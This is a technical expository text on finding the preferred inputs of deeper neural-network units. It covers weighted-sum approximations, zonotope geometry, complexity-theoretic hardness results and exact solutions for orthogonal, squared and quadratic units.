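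In the two-filter example, the weighted sum is (4, 0) + (−3, 1) = (1, 1), or (0.71, 0.71) when scaled to length 1. This input is 45 degrees away from the preferred input and gives f = 2.83, about 71% of the maximum. The error comes from including B's filter, even though B is off at the preferred input. A's filter alone would give the correct direction, but both connections equal 1, so the connection strengths don't indicate that B should be left out. In the example with a negative connection, the weighted sum is (1, −1), which gives f = 0 when scaled to length 1, although the maximum is 1.

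The weighted sum can also vanish. The units with weights (1, 0) and (−1, 0) together compute

ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(−x₁) = |x₁|

The preferred inputs are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and their weighted sum is (0, 0), which is a blank picture. Yet the unit responds strongly to the first pixel, whether it is bright or dark.

### When the weighted sum is close

Erhan and colleagues connect the weighted sum v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + … to the gradient. If no first-layer sigmoid is saturated, or on a flat part of its curve, the slopes sₖ(1 − sₖ) are similar and the gradient points roughly along this sum. For pre-activations between −1 and 1, for example, the slopes lie between 0.197 and 0.25.

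We can see the effect by replacing the ReLUs in the two-filter example with sigmoids. If inputs can have length at most 0.1, the preferred input is less than 2 degrees from the weighted sum. If the limit is 1, the larger pre-activations flatten A's sigmoid more than B's, and the preferred input is about (0.24, 0.97), which is 31 degrees from the weighted sum. It gives f = 1.29, compared with 1.14 for the weighted sum. Shorter inputs don't help with the original ReLUs because, without biases, halving an input halves every output, so the preferred pattern is the same at every length. For ReLUs, the weighted sum is the gradient only where every connected unit is on, and it gives the exact answer in even fewer cases.

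Erhan and colleagues also list practical drawbacks. Someone has to choose how many filters to include, and keeping only the most strongly connected ones can be misleading because it ignores the rest of the layer. In their experiments they kept 100 filters, a number they chose by eye.

"Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network" compared weighted sums of first-layer filters with activation maximization on second-layer units of a deep belief network trained on handwritten digits. The pictures often shared features, but activation maximization gave sharper patterns, and the weighted sums seemed to show only parts of what it found. The paper compared them by eye, without an objective measure. Scaling both pictures to the same length and running them through the network would show which activates the unit more, and so which is closer to its preferred input. This test would not show which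 picture helps a person understand the unit better.

### Expanded weights

Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) use the same idea in *Visualizing Weights*, where they call it "expanded weights". They multiply the weight matrices of adjacent layers, often ignoring the activation functions in between. In practice they compute a gradient through the network after removing each non-linear operation or replacing it with the closest linear one. The result usually connects a unit to units a few layers earlier, not to pixels.

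The examples come from InceptionV1, an image classifier. One unit responds to images with a black-and-white centre and gets its strongest inputs from units that distinguish black-and-white areas from coloured ones. The overall pattern isn't obvious from the individual connections, but expanding them one layer further back shows that together they detect an absence of colour in the centre. The method also helps with bottleneck layers, which squeeze information into a small number of units. These units often respond to several unrelated things, so it can be easier to skip them and look at the wider layer before them.

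Voss and colleagues also found a trained unit that behaves like |x₁|. It detects boundaries between fine and coarse texture, whichever side the fine texture is on, by combining units that detect fine texture on one side with units that detect it on the other. An earlier unit that responds to fine texture excites some of these detectors and inhibits others, depending on position. These effects cancel in the expanded weights, so the earlier unit appears to have almost no influence on the boundary detector, although its influence is strong in both directions.

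*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes weights as the most natural global components of a network because they give one unit's direct effect on another in every context. A product of weights across a ReLU layer doesn't have this property, because the effect disappears whenever the middle unit is off. Voss and colleagues suggest using the gradient for a particular image instead, or the largest gradient that any image can produce between two units. For |x₁|, the gradient is (1, 0) when the first pixel is positive and (−1, 0) when it is negative. Each gradient gives a preferred input, but the two sum to zero, which is a blank image.

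### The preferred input still has the greatest length allowed

Some deeper units still have a preferred input of length 1, as first-layer units do. Suppose that no first-layer filter connected to a second-layer unit is a weighted sum of the others, which requires at least as many pixels as filters. Then there is a pattern d with wₖ·d = 1 for every positive connection vₖ and wₖ·d = −1 for every negative one. Adding d to an image raises the pre-activations of the first-layer units that excite the second-layer unit and lowers those of the units that inhibit it. If the activation functions never decrease, the second-layer pre-activation can't fall. We can keep adding d until the image reaches length 1, so for every shorter image there is one of length 1 that is at least as good. If the activation functions always increase, the longer image is strictly better, so no preferred input can be shorter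 than 1.

In 2008 DiMattina and Zhang proved the more general theorem from the first-layer discussion, that the gradient never vanishes in certain layered networks. Backpropagation through such a network multiplies the gradient at each layer by positive slopes and then by a matrix that maps no non-zero vector to zero.

The theorem requires that no layer be wider than the one before, and many networks have layers wider than their input. However, *Adaptive stimulus optimization for sensory systems neuroscience* points out that only the units connecting the input to the unit in question count. A layer of 400 units that reads 196 pixels is too wide, but the theorem can still apply to a second-layer unit connected to only 20 of those 400 units. Its other connections have to be exactly zero, so the many very small connections in the network of Lee and colleagues would not be enough.

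When the condition fails, the preferred input can lie well inside the boundary. For example, two sigmoid units that read a single pixel x can feed a second-layer unit that computes

f(x) = sigmoid(5x + 2) − sigmoid(5x − 2)

This function peaks at 0.76 when x = 0 and falls to 0.05 at x = 1 and x = −1, so the unit's preferred input is a blank pixel. The same can happen in a large image if two filters are multiples of each other.

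An input of the right length can still be far from the best one. In the two-filter example, the pattern d is (0.25, 1.75), and adding it to a blank image leads to (0.14, 0.99). This input has length 1 but produces an activation of only 1.13 out of a possible 4. For a ten-by-ten image, knowing that the preferred input has length 1 reduces the search only from 100 dimensions to 99.

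## How hard is it to compute a deeper unit's preferred input exactly?

A second-layer unit that reads ReLU outputs has a formula for its preferred input if we allow the formula to compare a finite list of candidates. But the list can double with every unit we add to the first layer. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem needs, strongly suggests that no fast method of finding the preferred input works for all weights.

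### The longest sum of filters

Take a second-layer unit without biases whose connections v₁, …, vₙ are all positive:

f(x) = v₁ReLU(w₁·x) + … + vₙReLU(wₙ·x)

Write gⱼ = vⱼwⱼ for each first-layer filter multiplied by its connection. Since vⱼ is positive, vⱼReLU(wⱼ·x) equals ReLU(gⱼ·x), which is the larger of gⱼ·x and 0. Each term is therefore the better of two options, including gⱼ·x in the total or leaving it out. Choosing the better option for every term amounts to choosing the best subset S of the filters:

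f(x) = the maximum over all subsets S of s(S)·x, where s(S) is the sum of the gⱼ in S

This makes the unit a maxout unit with 2ⁿ weighted sums. As with any maxout unit, we compare the highest values that the sums can reach, which here are the lengths ‖s(S)‖, so

the maximum of f = the length of the longest sum s(S)

and the preferred input is that sum divided by its length. In the earlier two-filter example, g₁ = (4, 0) for unit A and g₂ = (−3, 1) for unit B.

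| Subset | Sum | Length | Scaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0) | 4 | (1, 0) |
| B | (−3, 1) | 3.16 | (−0.95, 0.32) |
| A and B | (1, 1) | 1.41 | (0.71, 0.71) |

The longest sum is (4, 0), so the preferred input is (1, 0), as before. The sum for A and B together has length 1.41, but that is not the activation at (0.71, 0.71), because B is off there.

The longest sum, s, never has this mismatch. Removing a filter gⱼ from the best subset can't make the sum longer, so ‖s − gⱼ‖² ≤ ‖s‖², which gives gⱼ·s ≥ ‖gⱼ‖²/2. Every non-zero filter in the subset is therefore on at the preferred input. Similarly, adding a filter can't make the sum longer, so every non-zero filter outside the subset is off.

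First-layer biases only add a term to each subset's value, which becomes ‖s(S)‖ plus the sum of vⱼbⱼ over j in S. We still pick the subset with the highest value.

With 50 first-layer units there are about 10¹⁵ subsets, and a computer that checks a billion per second would take 13 days to check them all. With 400 units, as in the network of Lee and colleagues, there are about 10¹²⁰ subsets.

### Zonotopes

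The sums can be pictured using a zonotope, the set of all points λ₁g₁ + … + λₙgₙ in which every λⱼ is between 0 and 1. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks* (Bach, 2014) describes it as a sum of line segments that start at the origin. In two dimensions it is a polygon whose opposite sides are parallel. The two-filter example gives a parallelogram with corners (0, 0), (4, 0), (1, 1) and (−3, 1).

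The point of a zonotope farthest from the origin is always a corner, and every corner can be written with each λⱼ equal to 0 or 1. The preferred input lies in the direction from the origin to the farthest corner.

Some subsets of filters have sums that are not corners of the zonotope. *Parameterized Complexity of Lₚ-Lipschitz Constants for Input Convex Neural Networks* (Das, Froese and colleagues, 2026) shows the zonotope for the filters (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), which has eight subsets but only six corners. Two subsets, the third filter alone and the first two together, both sum to (1, 1), which lies inside the hexagon. Neither can be an active set, because the third unit is on whenever the first two are and off whenever both are off. Each of the six corners is the gradient of f in one linear region. The corner farthest from the origin is (2, 2), so the preferred input is (0.71, 0.71),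 with an activation of 2.83.

Das and colleagues were studying the Lipschitz constant of f, the fastest rate at which the output can change as the input moves. For a unit of this kind, that rate is the length of the longest gradient, which is the distance from the origin to the farthest corner. It therefore equals the unit's maximum activation over the unit ball, so results about how sensitive networks are to small changes in the input also apply to preferred inputs.

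### Why a fast formula is unlikely

A method runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that such methods can solve, and NP is the class for which they can check a proposed solution. For example, the problem of whether any subset of the filters has a sum of at least a given length is in NP, because we can add up a proposed subset and measure the result. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Finding such a method would prove that P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false.

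According to Das and colleagues, Bodlaender and co-authors proved in 1990 that finding the greatest length in a zonotope is NP-hard. We can see why with a standard NP-hard problem called maximum cut. A graph is a set of nodes, some of them joined by edges, and the task is to split the nodes into two groups with as many edges as possible between the groups.

To turn this into a preferred-input problem, we make one first-layer unit for each node and one pixel for each edge. For each edge, the unit at one end gets a weight of 1 on that pixel, the unit at the other end gets −1, and all other units get 0. All second-layer connections are 1. When we add up the filters in a subset S, an edge with both ends in S contributes 1 − 1 = 0, and an edge with neither end in S also contributes 0. Only edges that leave S contribute 1 or −1, so

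‖s(S)‖² = the number of edges between S and the remaining nodes

The unit's maximum activation is therefore the square root of the maximum cut. For a triangle, the best split cuts two of the three edges, so the maximum is √2. If we could compute preferred inputs in polynomial time, we could read off the best split of any graph from the units that are on. The weighted-sum approximation doesn't help here, because the filters of any such graph add up to zero, which leaves the picture blank.

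The problem remains NP-hard even if no filter is a weighted sum of the others. Giving each of the n units an extra pixel of its own, with weight 1/n, makes the filters linearly independent. This adds at most 1/n to any squared length, which is less than the effect of cutting one more edge, so the greatest length still comes from a split that cuts the most edges. Knauer, König and Werner (2018) report a similar result for zonotopes built from linearly independent segments in *Fixed Parameter Complexity and Approximability of Norm Maximization*. Linear independence guarantees that a preferred input has the full length allowed, but it doesn't make the direction easy to find.

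Whether a second-layer ReLU unit's preferred input has a closed form thus depends on what counts as a closed form. A finite expression exists, but no expression that varies continuously with the weights can work for every unit, because the preferred input can jump as the weights change. An expression that we could evaluate in polynomial time for all weights would imply P = NP.

A correct answer is also hard to recognize. If gradient ascent finds the longest sum, we can quickly compute its length, but nobody knows a quick general way to confirm that no other subset has a longer sum.

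### Images with few pixels

If the image has only a few pixels, most subsets of the filters can't be active sets, and we can list the ones that can. With n filters and d pixels, the number of possible active sets grows roughly like n^(d−1). Fifty filters in general position have 100 possible active sets with two pixels, 2,452 with three and about 5.2 billion with ten. With 50 or more pixels, all 2⁵⁰ subsets can be active sets.

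*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) describes the listing procedure for deeper networks. The n units of the first layer divide the input space into at most about n^d regions. The exponent is d instead of d − 1 because this count allows biases. Inside each region, the pre-activations of the next layer are linear, so its units divide the region again in the same way. For a unit in layer ℓ, the total running time is about n^((ℓ−1)d) times a polynomial in the size of the network. In every final region, the unit's pre-activation is linear, and maximizing it there is a much easier convex problem.

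These running times are polynomial in n for any fixed d, but the exponent of n grows with d. A better method would confine the rapid growth to a factor that depends only on d, as in 2^d × n². With n = 1,000 filters and d = 10 pixels, n^(d−1) is 10²⁷, while 2^d × n² is about a billion. Problems that have a method of this second type are called fixed-parameter tractable, or FPT.

Froese and colleagues posed the existence of such a method as an open problem at the COLT conference in 2025. The answers since then rely on W[1]-hardness. A W[1]-hard problem is at least as hard, in this sense, as finding a clique of k nodes in a graph, meaning k nodes that are all joined to one another, with k in the role of d. Nobody has found an FPT method for finding cliques.

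Das and colleagues proved that the problem with positive connections is W[1]-hard. They start with a graph in which each node has one of k colours and ask whether it contains a clique with one node of each colour. They then build a unit whose input has 2k pixels, two per colour, and assign each node a direction in the plane of its colour's two pixels. One group of filters makes the activation highest when the input points in one node's direction in every plane. A second, weaker group adds a small bonus for each pair of those nodes joined by an edge. The maximum activation reaches a threshold only if the graph contains the clique.

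Several groups and an automated AI pipeline independently found proofs in 2026. The pipeline's version needs 2k + 1 pixels. Das and colleagues began with constructions that language models had found from basic prompts. They report repairing gaps in the models' proofs before writing out the argument themselves.

The difficulty also depends on the limit on the input. With positive connections, f is convex, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the allowed set if that set has corners. If the absolute pixel values can sum to at most 1, the set has only 2d corners, each with a single bright or dark pixel. For a ten-by-ten image, we can try all 200. If every pixel can range from −1 to 1, there are 2^d corners, which is manageable for ten pixels but not for 100. Das and colleagues list the corresponding results for zonotopes, a polynomial-time method for the first limit and a fixed-parameter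 tractable (FPT) method for the second. If the limit is on Euclidean length, the allowed set is a ball, which has no corners to try.

### Settling for nearly the maximum

With positive connections, an input close to the preferred one always activates the unit nearly as much. Let s be the longest sum and u an input of length 1 at an angle θ to it. The activation f(u) is at least s·u, which equals ‖s‖ cos θ. If we try eight directions spaced 45 degrees apart in two dimensions, one of them is within 22.5 degrees of the preferred input, so the best of the eight gives at least 92% of the maximum.

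In more dimensions we need many more directions. *Optimal Zonotope Containment via Adaptive Gaussian Sampling* (Eisenbrand, Rothvoss and colleagues, 2026) cites a method that gets within a fraction ε of the maximum. Its running time grows linearly with the number of filters but contains a factor of (1 + 2/ε)^d, where d is the number of pixels. For ε = 10%, that factor is 9,261 for three pixels and about 10¹³² for 100.

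A weaker guarantee is possible in polynomial time for any number of pixels. Bach points out that a method Nesterov published in 1998 maximizes quadratic functions over zonotopes to within a constant factor. It replaces each yes-or-no choice with a vector, solves the resulting convex problem and then rounds the vectors back to choices. Squared length is a quadratic function, and the method guarantees 2/π of its maximum on average, so it can find an input that gives √(2/π), or about 80%, of the unit's maximum activation. That input may still look quite different from the preferred one, because unrelated subsets can have sums of similar length. For other limits on the input, Eisenbrand and colleagues give a polynomial-time method whose guarantee worsens with the number of pixels d, by a factor of order √(d/log d).

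### Negative connections

Negative connections remove these guarantees. In the earlier example f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2ReLU(x₂), the maximum is 1 at (1, 0), but f is 0 at (0.71, 0.71), which is 45 degrees away. With positive connections, f would have to be at least 0.71 there.

Bach also described this case geometrically, while studying how to train a network by adding one unit at a time. In that problem the known vectors are data and the unknown vector is the new unit's weights, but the mathematics is the same. Multiply each filter by the size of its connection, and let Z₊ be the zonotope of the filters with positive connections and Z₋ the zonotope of those with negative connections. The maximum of f over the unit ball is the greatest distance from any point of Z₊ to the nearest point of Z₋.

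In the example, Z₊ is the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and Z₋ is the segment from (0, 0) to (0, 2). The point of Z₊ farthest from Z₋ is (1, 1), and its nearest point in Z₋ is (0, 1). The distance between them is 1, and the direction from (0, 1) to (1, 1) is (1, 0), which is the preferred input. The nearest point is halfway along Z₋, so the negative unit counts as neither fully on nor fully off, and the preferred input lies on the border between two linear regions.

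A deeper unit's preferred input still has a finite expression. Each of the n first-layer units can be on, off or exactly at its border, which gives 3ⁿ cases. In each case, we take the part of the gradient that runs along the chosen borders and scale it to length 1. Among these candidates and the blank image, the one that activates the deeper unit most is a preferred input.

According to Bach, finding the maximum is NP-hard, and so is getting within a constant factor of it. Froese and colleagues go further, with a construction built from spikes. Three ReLU units can produce a spike in one pixel x:

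8ReLU(x − a + ⅛) − 16ReLU(x − a) + 8ReLU(x − a − ⅛)

This spike is 1 at x = a and 0 whenever x is more than ⅛ from a. It needs a negative connection, because a convex function can't rise and then fall. Froese and colleagues use one pixel for each colour in a coloured graph. They give each node a whole number and place a spike at that number in the pixel for the node's colour. For each edge, they add a spike in the sum of its two nodes' pixels, at the sum of the nodes' numbers. They choose the numbers so that no two of these sums are equal. With three colours, three node spikes and three edge spikes can all reach 1 together only if the graph has a clique with one node of each colour. The maximum is 6 if such a clique exists and at most 5 otherwise.

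Subtracting 5 makes the maximum 1 if the clique exists and at most 0 if it doesn't. A method that approximates the maximum within any factor, even a million, must distinguish a positive maximum from a maximum of zero, so it would determine whether the clique exists.

Froese and colleagues state this result for inputs in a region with flat sides, such as a large box, but it carries over to the unit ball for units without biases. They show how to remove the biases from the construction by adding one pixel, without changing whether f is positive anywhere. Without biases, halving an input halves f, so if f is positive anywhere, it is also positive somewhere in the ball. Approximating the maximum over the ball within any factor is therefore also NP-hard. The same construction shows that the problem is W[1]-hard, and Froese and colleagues prove hardness for the higher classes W[2], W[3] and so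 on as the network gets deeper.

### A refuted hypothesis

Both papers also call listing the regions "essentially optimal", a stronger claim than W[1]-hardness. It relies on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a conjecture about a logic problem called 3-SAT. The task is to decide whether m true-or-false variables can be set so that every condition in a list holds, where each condition involves at most three variables. Under the ETH, no method solves 3-SAT in 2^o(m) steps, so the exponent must grow at least in proportion to m. If the ETH is true, no method for computing preferred inputs can replace the exponent d in the running time of listing with one that grows more slowly than d.

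The ETH is false. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method that beats the bound, found by an internal Claude model, with a computer-checked proof in Lean. OpenAI announced a separate refutation in the same week of October 2026. The argument that listing is essentially optimal assumed the ETH, so it no longer supports that conclusion. The same applies to a bound on approximation that Das and colleagues report, under which the computation needed for higher accuracy must grow exponentially with the number of pixels.

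This doesn't give us a faster way to find preferred inputs, because the proofs show how to turn a fast method for preferred inputs into a fast method for 3-SAT, not the other way round. The new methods also have no practical use at present. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on any problem with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

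The problem is NP-hard whether or not the ETH holds, so a polynomial-time formula for all weights would still prove P = NP. But Lokshtanov, Marx and Saurabh point out in *Lower bounds based on the Exponential Time Hypothesis* that NP-hardness doesn't establish how far beyond polynomial the running time must go. The ETH gives such a bound. Without it, an exact method that takes 2^√n steps instead of 2ⁿ is conceivable even if P and NP differ. For 400 filters, that method would take about a million steps.

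W[1]-hardness is now weaker evidence of intractability. The constructions that turn cliques into preferred inputs are still correct, so an FPT method for preferred inputs would give one for cliques. But the main argument for treating W[1]-hard problems as intractable was that the ETH ruled out an FPT method for cliques. Without that argument, the evidence is mostly that people have long failed to find such a method.

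### Sigmoid units

If the first layer consists of sigmoid units, there are no linear regions to list. A preferred input must then satisfy a set of equations that contain both the pixels and exponentials of the pixels. Nobody knows a general solution in terms of ordinary functions, although that doesn't prove that none exists. For these units, "exact" can only mean computing the preferred input to as many digits as we want.

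Bach's results for hard-threshold units imply that finding a deeper unit's preferred input is also NP-hard for sigmoid units if their weights can be very large. Maximizing a weighted sum of thresholds includes the problem of finding the plane that best separates two sets of points, which is NP-hard to solve even approximately. Multiplying a sigmoid unit's incoming weights by a large number makes it almost a threshold unit, so the sigmoid version can come as close as we like to the threshold maximum. It can't exceed that maximum because a sigmoid is an average of thresholds at different positions, and in Bach's examples every filter gives one particular pixel the same weight, so moving all the thresholds together is equivalent to changing that pixel.

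Having only positive connections makes the exact maximum easier to find with ReLUs, but not with sigmoids. Since sigmoid(−z) = 1 − sigmoid(z), we can flip a negative connection to positive, reverse the signs of that first-layer unit's weights and bias, and change f only by a constant. Every sigmoid problem with mixed signs is therefore equivalent to one with only positive connections, so the positive case is just as hard.

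The argument doesn't cover sigmoid units with weights of moderate size. For small enough weights and inputs, the weighted-sum approximation is close. How the difficulty grows between these extremes is an open question.

### Hard cases and trained networks

All of these hardness results are about the worst case. If P and NP differ, any method that works for all weights must be slow on some of them. The weights in the proofs encode graphs, and there is no obvious reason why training would produce such weights. Erhan and colleagues' searches often agreed across random starts, which suggests that some trained units are much easier than the worst case, but this agreement doesn't prove that the searches found the maximum.

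NP-hardness concerns how computing time grows with the size of the problem, so small cases can still be solved exactly. If a second-layer ReLU unit has positive connections to 20 first-layer units, there are about a million subsets of those units to check, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds, however many pixels the image has. For units with more of these connections, an exact solver can discard whole groups of subsets without checking each one, but how many it can discard depends on the weights.

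## Which deeper units do have an exact solution?

The hardness results cover networks of ReLU or sigmoid units with arbitrary weights. If we restrict the weights or change the activation function, we can compute the preferred inputs of some deeper units exactly and quickly. The easiest case is a network with no activation functions.

### Linear layers

If the first layer is linear, a second-layer unit's preferred input is the weighted sum v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ + …, scaled to length 1. In matrix form this sum is Wᵀv, where the rows of W are the first-layer filters. Each further linear layer adds one more matrix to the product, so the formula works at any depth.

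The drawback is that a stack of linear layers can compute only what a single linear layer can. *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025) reports that on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, a linear model reached 23% accuracy and a network with one layer of ReLU units reached 85.7%.

### ReLU units with orthogonal filters

Suppose the first layer consists of ReLU units without biases, and its filters are orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and is at right angles to the others. The preferred input of a second-layer unit is then the weighted sum of the filters with positive connections, scaled to length 1.

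To prove this, let aₖ = wₖ·x. These numbers are the coordinates of x along perpendicular axes, so their squares add up to at most ‖x‖², which is at most 1. Terms with negative connections can only lower the total. Writing Σ₊ for a sum over the positive connections, we get

f(x) ≤ Σ₊ vₖ|aₖ| ≤ √(Σ₊ vₖ²)

where the second step is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. If x is the scaled sum of the positively connected filters, each of their coordinates aₖ is vₖ divided by √(Σ₊ vₖ²), and the other coordinates are zero. The units with negative connections therefore stay off, and f(x) reaches the bound.

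For example, let three filters read one pixel each, with connections 3, 4 and −2. The preferred input is (0.6, 0.8, 0), with an activation of 5. The full weighted sum, (3, 4, −2), gives only 4.64 when scaled to length 1, because part of its length goes to making the third pixel negative, and the third unit is already off when that pixel is zero. The same rule holds for orthogonal filters of different lengths, since we can scale each filter to length 1 and multiply its connection by the original length.

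Biases break the rule. The function ReLU(x₁ − 0.9) + ReLU(x₂) has orthonormal filters and equal connections, but its preferred input is (0, 1), where it equals 1, rather than (0.71, 0.71), where it equals 0.71. Orthogonality is also hard to satisfy, because there can't be more orthogonal filters than pixels. For example, the 400 filters Lee and colleagues trained on 196-pixel patches can't all be orthogonal.

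### Filters that don't oppose each other

If all connections are positive, the full weighted sum is exact whenever no two filters have a negative dot product, so the filters don't have to be orthogonal.

Without biases, the preferred input of such a unit is the longest subset sum s(S) of the filters gₖ = vₖwₖ, scaled to length 1. We therefore only have to show that no subset has a longer sum than the full set. Let s be the sum of all the gₖ and r the sum of those outside S, so that s = s(S) + r. Then

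‖s‖² = ‖s(S)‖² + 2s(S)·r + ‖r‖²

The middle term is a sum of dot products between filters, none of which is negative, so ‖s‖ is at least ‖s(S)‖.

This condition is sufficient but not necessary. The filters (4, 0) and (−1, 3) have a dot product of −4, but their sum, (3, 3), is longer than either of them, so it still gives the preferred input. For the filters (4, 0) and (−3, 1), whose dot product is −12, the weighted sum does not give the preferred input.

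Das and colleagues mention uses in optimal control and optimal transport for networks whose connections above the first layer are all non-negative by design. This design meets the requirement on the connections but doesn't guarantee the one on the filters. A layer of edge detectors, for instance, is likely to contain pairs of filters that differ only in having light and dark swapped, and the dot product of such a pair is negative.

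If the first-layer weights are also non-negative and there are no biases, the formula holds at any depth. Setting an image's negative pixels to zero can't lower any unit's output or increase the image's norm, so we only need to consider non-negative images. For these, every ReLU passes its input through unchanged, so the network is linear. Multiplying the weight matrices gives each unit a single weight vector over the pixels, and normalizing that vector gives the unit's preferred input.

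### Squared activations

Now replace the ReLUs with squares, so that the second-layer unit computes

f(x) = v₁(w₁·x)² + v₂(w₂·x)² + … = xᵀAx, where A = v₁w₁w₁ᵀ + v₂w₂w₂ᵀ + …

Here wₖwₖᵀ is a square table of numbers whose entry in row i and column j is the product of the filter's weights on pixels i and j. An eigenvector of A is a non-zero vector e that A simply multiplies by a number μ, called its eigenvalue, so Ae = μe. Because A is symmetric, it has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors e₁, e₂, … of length 1. We number them from the largest eigenvalue down.

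If the coordinates of x along these eigenvectors are c₁, c₂, …, then

f(x) = μ₁c₁² + μ₂c₂² + …

For an input of length 1, the squares c₁², c₂², … add up to 1, so f(x) is an average of the eigenvalues weighted by these squares. It can't exceed μ₁, and it equals μ₁ at e₁. The preferred inputs are therefore e₁ and −e₁, and there are others only if several eigenvalues tie for the largest. If every eigenvalue is negative and shorter inputs are allowed, the blank image is best.

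For the filters (4, 0) and (−3, 1) with connections of 1, A has 25 and 1 on its diagonal and −3 off the diagonal. Its largest eigenvalue is about 25.4, with eigenvector (0.99, −0.12). This lies between the directions of (4, 0) and (3, −1), the second filter with its sign reversed. Squaring removes the sign of w·x, so this input produces a large response from both filters, whereas with a ReLU it would activate only the first.

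Every local maximum of f is also a global maximum. At any eigenvector eᵢ with a smaller eigenvalue than e₁, turning the input towards e₁ by a small angle t raises f from μᵢ to μᵢcos²t + μ₁sin²t. Gradient ascent can stall at such a point only if it lands there exactly.

Whether e₁ counts as a closed form again depends on which operations are permitted. With two pixels, the quadratic formula gives the eigenvalues. With five or more, there is no general formula that uses only arithmetic and roots. But the problem is easy in practice, because standard software computes eigenvectors to high accuracy in a number of steps that grows roughly as the cube of the number of pixels.

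### A product of two linear functions

A unit that multiplies two weighted sums, (u·x)(v·x), has a preferred input that we can write out in full. Let û = u/‖u‖ and v̂ = v/‖v‖. Then

(û·x)(v̂·x) = ¼((û + v̂)·x)² − ¼((û − v̂)·x)²

Dropping the last term can only raise the value, so the product is at most ¼‖û + v̂‖², or (1 + û·v̂)/2. The vectors û + v̂ and û − v̂ are at right angles, because û and v̂ have the same length. At x = (û + v̂)/‖û + v̂‖ the last term is therefore zero, and the product reaches the bound. Putting the lengths back in, the highest activation is

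(‖u‖‖v‖ + u·v)/2

The negative of this input does equally well. If u and v point in opposite directions, the sum û + v̂ is zero and the formula fails. The product is then never positive, and any input at right angles to u gives the maximum of 0.

The simplest example is x₁x₂, where u = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1). Its preferred inputs are (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, −0.71), with an activation of ½, and the activation is zero if either pixel is zero. We have to normalize u and v before adding them. For u = (10, 0) and v = (0, 1), the unit computes 10x₁x₂ and has the same preferred inputs, with an activation of 5. Scaling u + v = (10, 1) to length 1 gives an activation of only 0.99.

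### Adding a linear term

If a squared unit has a bias b, expanding (w·x + b)² produces a linear term as well as a quadratic one. Berkes and Wiskott solve this more general problem. They write the unit as

g(x) = ½xᵀHx + f·x + c

where H is a symmetric matrix, f is now a vector of linear weights, and c is a constant. For inputs of length exactly r, a Lagrange multiplier λ gives the condition Hx + f = λx, so

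x = (λI − H)⁻¹f

where I is the identity matrix. Many values of λ satisfy this equation together with some x, but at a maximum λ can't be smaller than H's largest eigenvalue, μ₁. Along each eigenvector eᵢ, the coordinate of x is (f·eᵢ)/(λ − μᵢ), which shrinks as λ grows. The length of x therefore falls steadily for λ above μ₁, and there is at most one λ in that range that gives the length r. Berkes and Wiskott show that it lies between μ₁ and μ₁ + ‖f‖/r. They find it by bisection: try the middle of the interval, keep the half that contains the right length, and repeat. A search over hundreds of pixels has become a search over one number.

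This x is a global maximum, by the same penalty argument used for brightness caps. For λ > μ₁, g(x) − ½λ‖x‖² has a single peak, at this x. All inputs of length r have the same penalty, so none of them has a higher g than this x.

For example, g(x) = x₁² + x₁ + 3x₂ has linear weights f = (1, 3), which point 72 degrees away from the top eigenvector, (1, 0). The table shows how the preferred input changes with the permitted length.

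| Length r | λ | Preferred input | Angle to the top eigenvector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 31.8 | (0.03, 0.09) | 70° |
| 1 | 3.70 | (0.59, 0.81) | 54° |
| 1.41 | 3 | (1, 1) | 45° |
| 10 | 2.10 | (9.90, 1.43) | 8° |

Halving an input halves the linear term but quarters the quadratic one, so the linear term dominates at small r and the preferred pattern is close to f. At large r the quadratic term dominates, and the pattern approaches the top eigenvector. Changing r therefore changes the pattern, whereas for a first-layer unit it only scales it. A published picture of the preferred input for a unit with a quadratic term means little without the value of r.

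The search needs a small change when f is perpendicular to the top eigenvector. With f = (0, 3) in the example, x = (0, 3/λ), whose length stays below 1.5 while λ is above 2. To reach a greater length r, we set λ = 2 and add a multiple of the top eigenvector, in either direction, that brings the length of x to r. At r = 2.5 this gives two equally good inputs, (2, 1.5) and (−2, 1.5).

### When many inputs are equally good

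Berkes and Wiskott applied these tools to a model of complex cells, neurons in the visual cortex that respond to stripes of a certain orientation wherever the light and dark bands fall. They moved a 16-by-16-pixel window across natural images and trained quadratic functions to make their outputs change as slowly as possible.

In one of these units, the two largest eigenvalues are 6.56 and 6.54. Their eigenvectors, e₁ and e₂, are Gabor patterns with the same orientation and stripe width, but with stripes shifted by a quarter of a cycle relative to each other. Any mixture cos(α)e₁ + sin(α)e₂ has length 1 and gives a quadratic term between 3.27 and 3.28. Varying α through 360 degrees moves the stripes across the patch, so the unit has a ring of inputs that are almost as good as the single best one. When Berkes and Wiskott started from the exact optimum, which includes the unit's small linear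 term, and shifted the stripes by a quarter of a cycle, the output was still 99.6% of the maximum. When they changed the orientation instead, the output fell below 80% of the maximum after the input vector had turned 55 degrees in the space of images.

A single picture of this unit would look like that of an ordinary first-layer edge detector, but their eigenvalues differ. The filters are less informative for squared units than for ReLU units, because different filters can produce the same function. For example, x₁² + x₂² equals ½(x₁ + x₂)² + ½(x₁ − x₂)². When Berkes and Wiskott randomly rotated their unit's filters in this way, the new filters looked less structured, although the function hadn't changed.

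They also warn against reading every eigenvector as one of the unit's preferred patterns. Only the ones with the largest and smallest eigenvalues are optimal stimuli. The others describe changes to the best input that reduce the unit's response to varying degrees. Such a change can look like noise on its own but produce, say, a slightly curved edge when added to the best input.

*Visualization of optimal stimuli and invariances for Tiled Convolutional Neural Networks* extends the idea to units that aren't quadratic. It finds the preferred input by numerical search, then fits a quadratic function around it. The eigenvectors of that function describe the unit only near that input.

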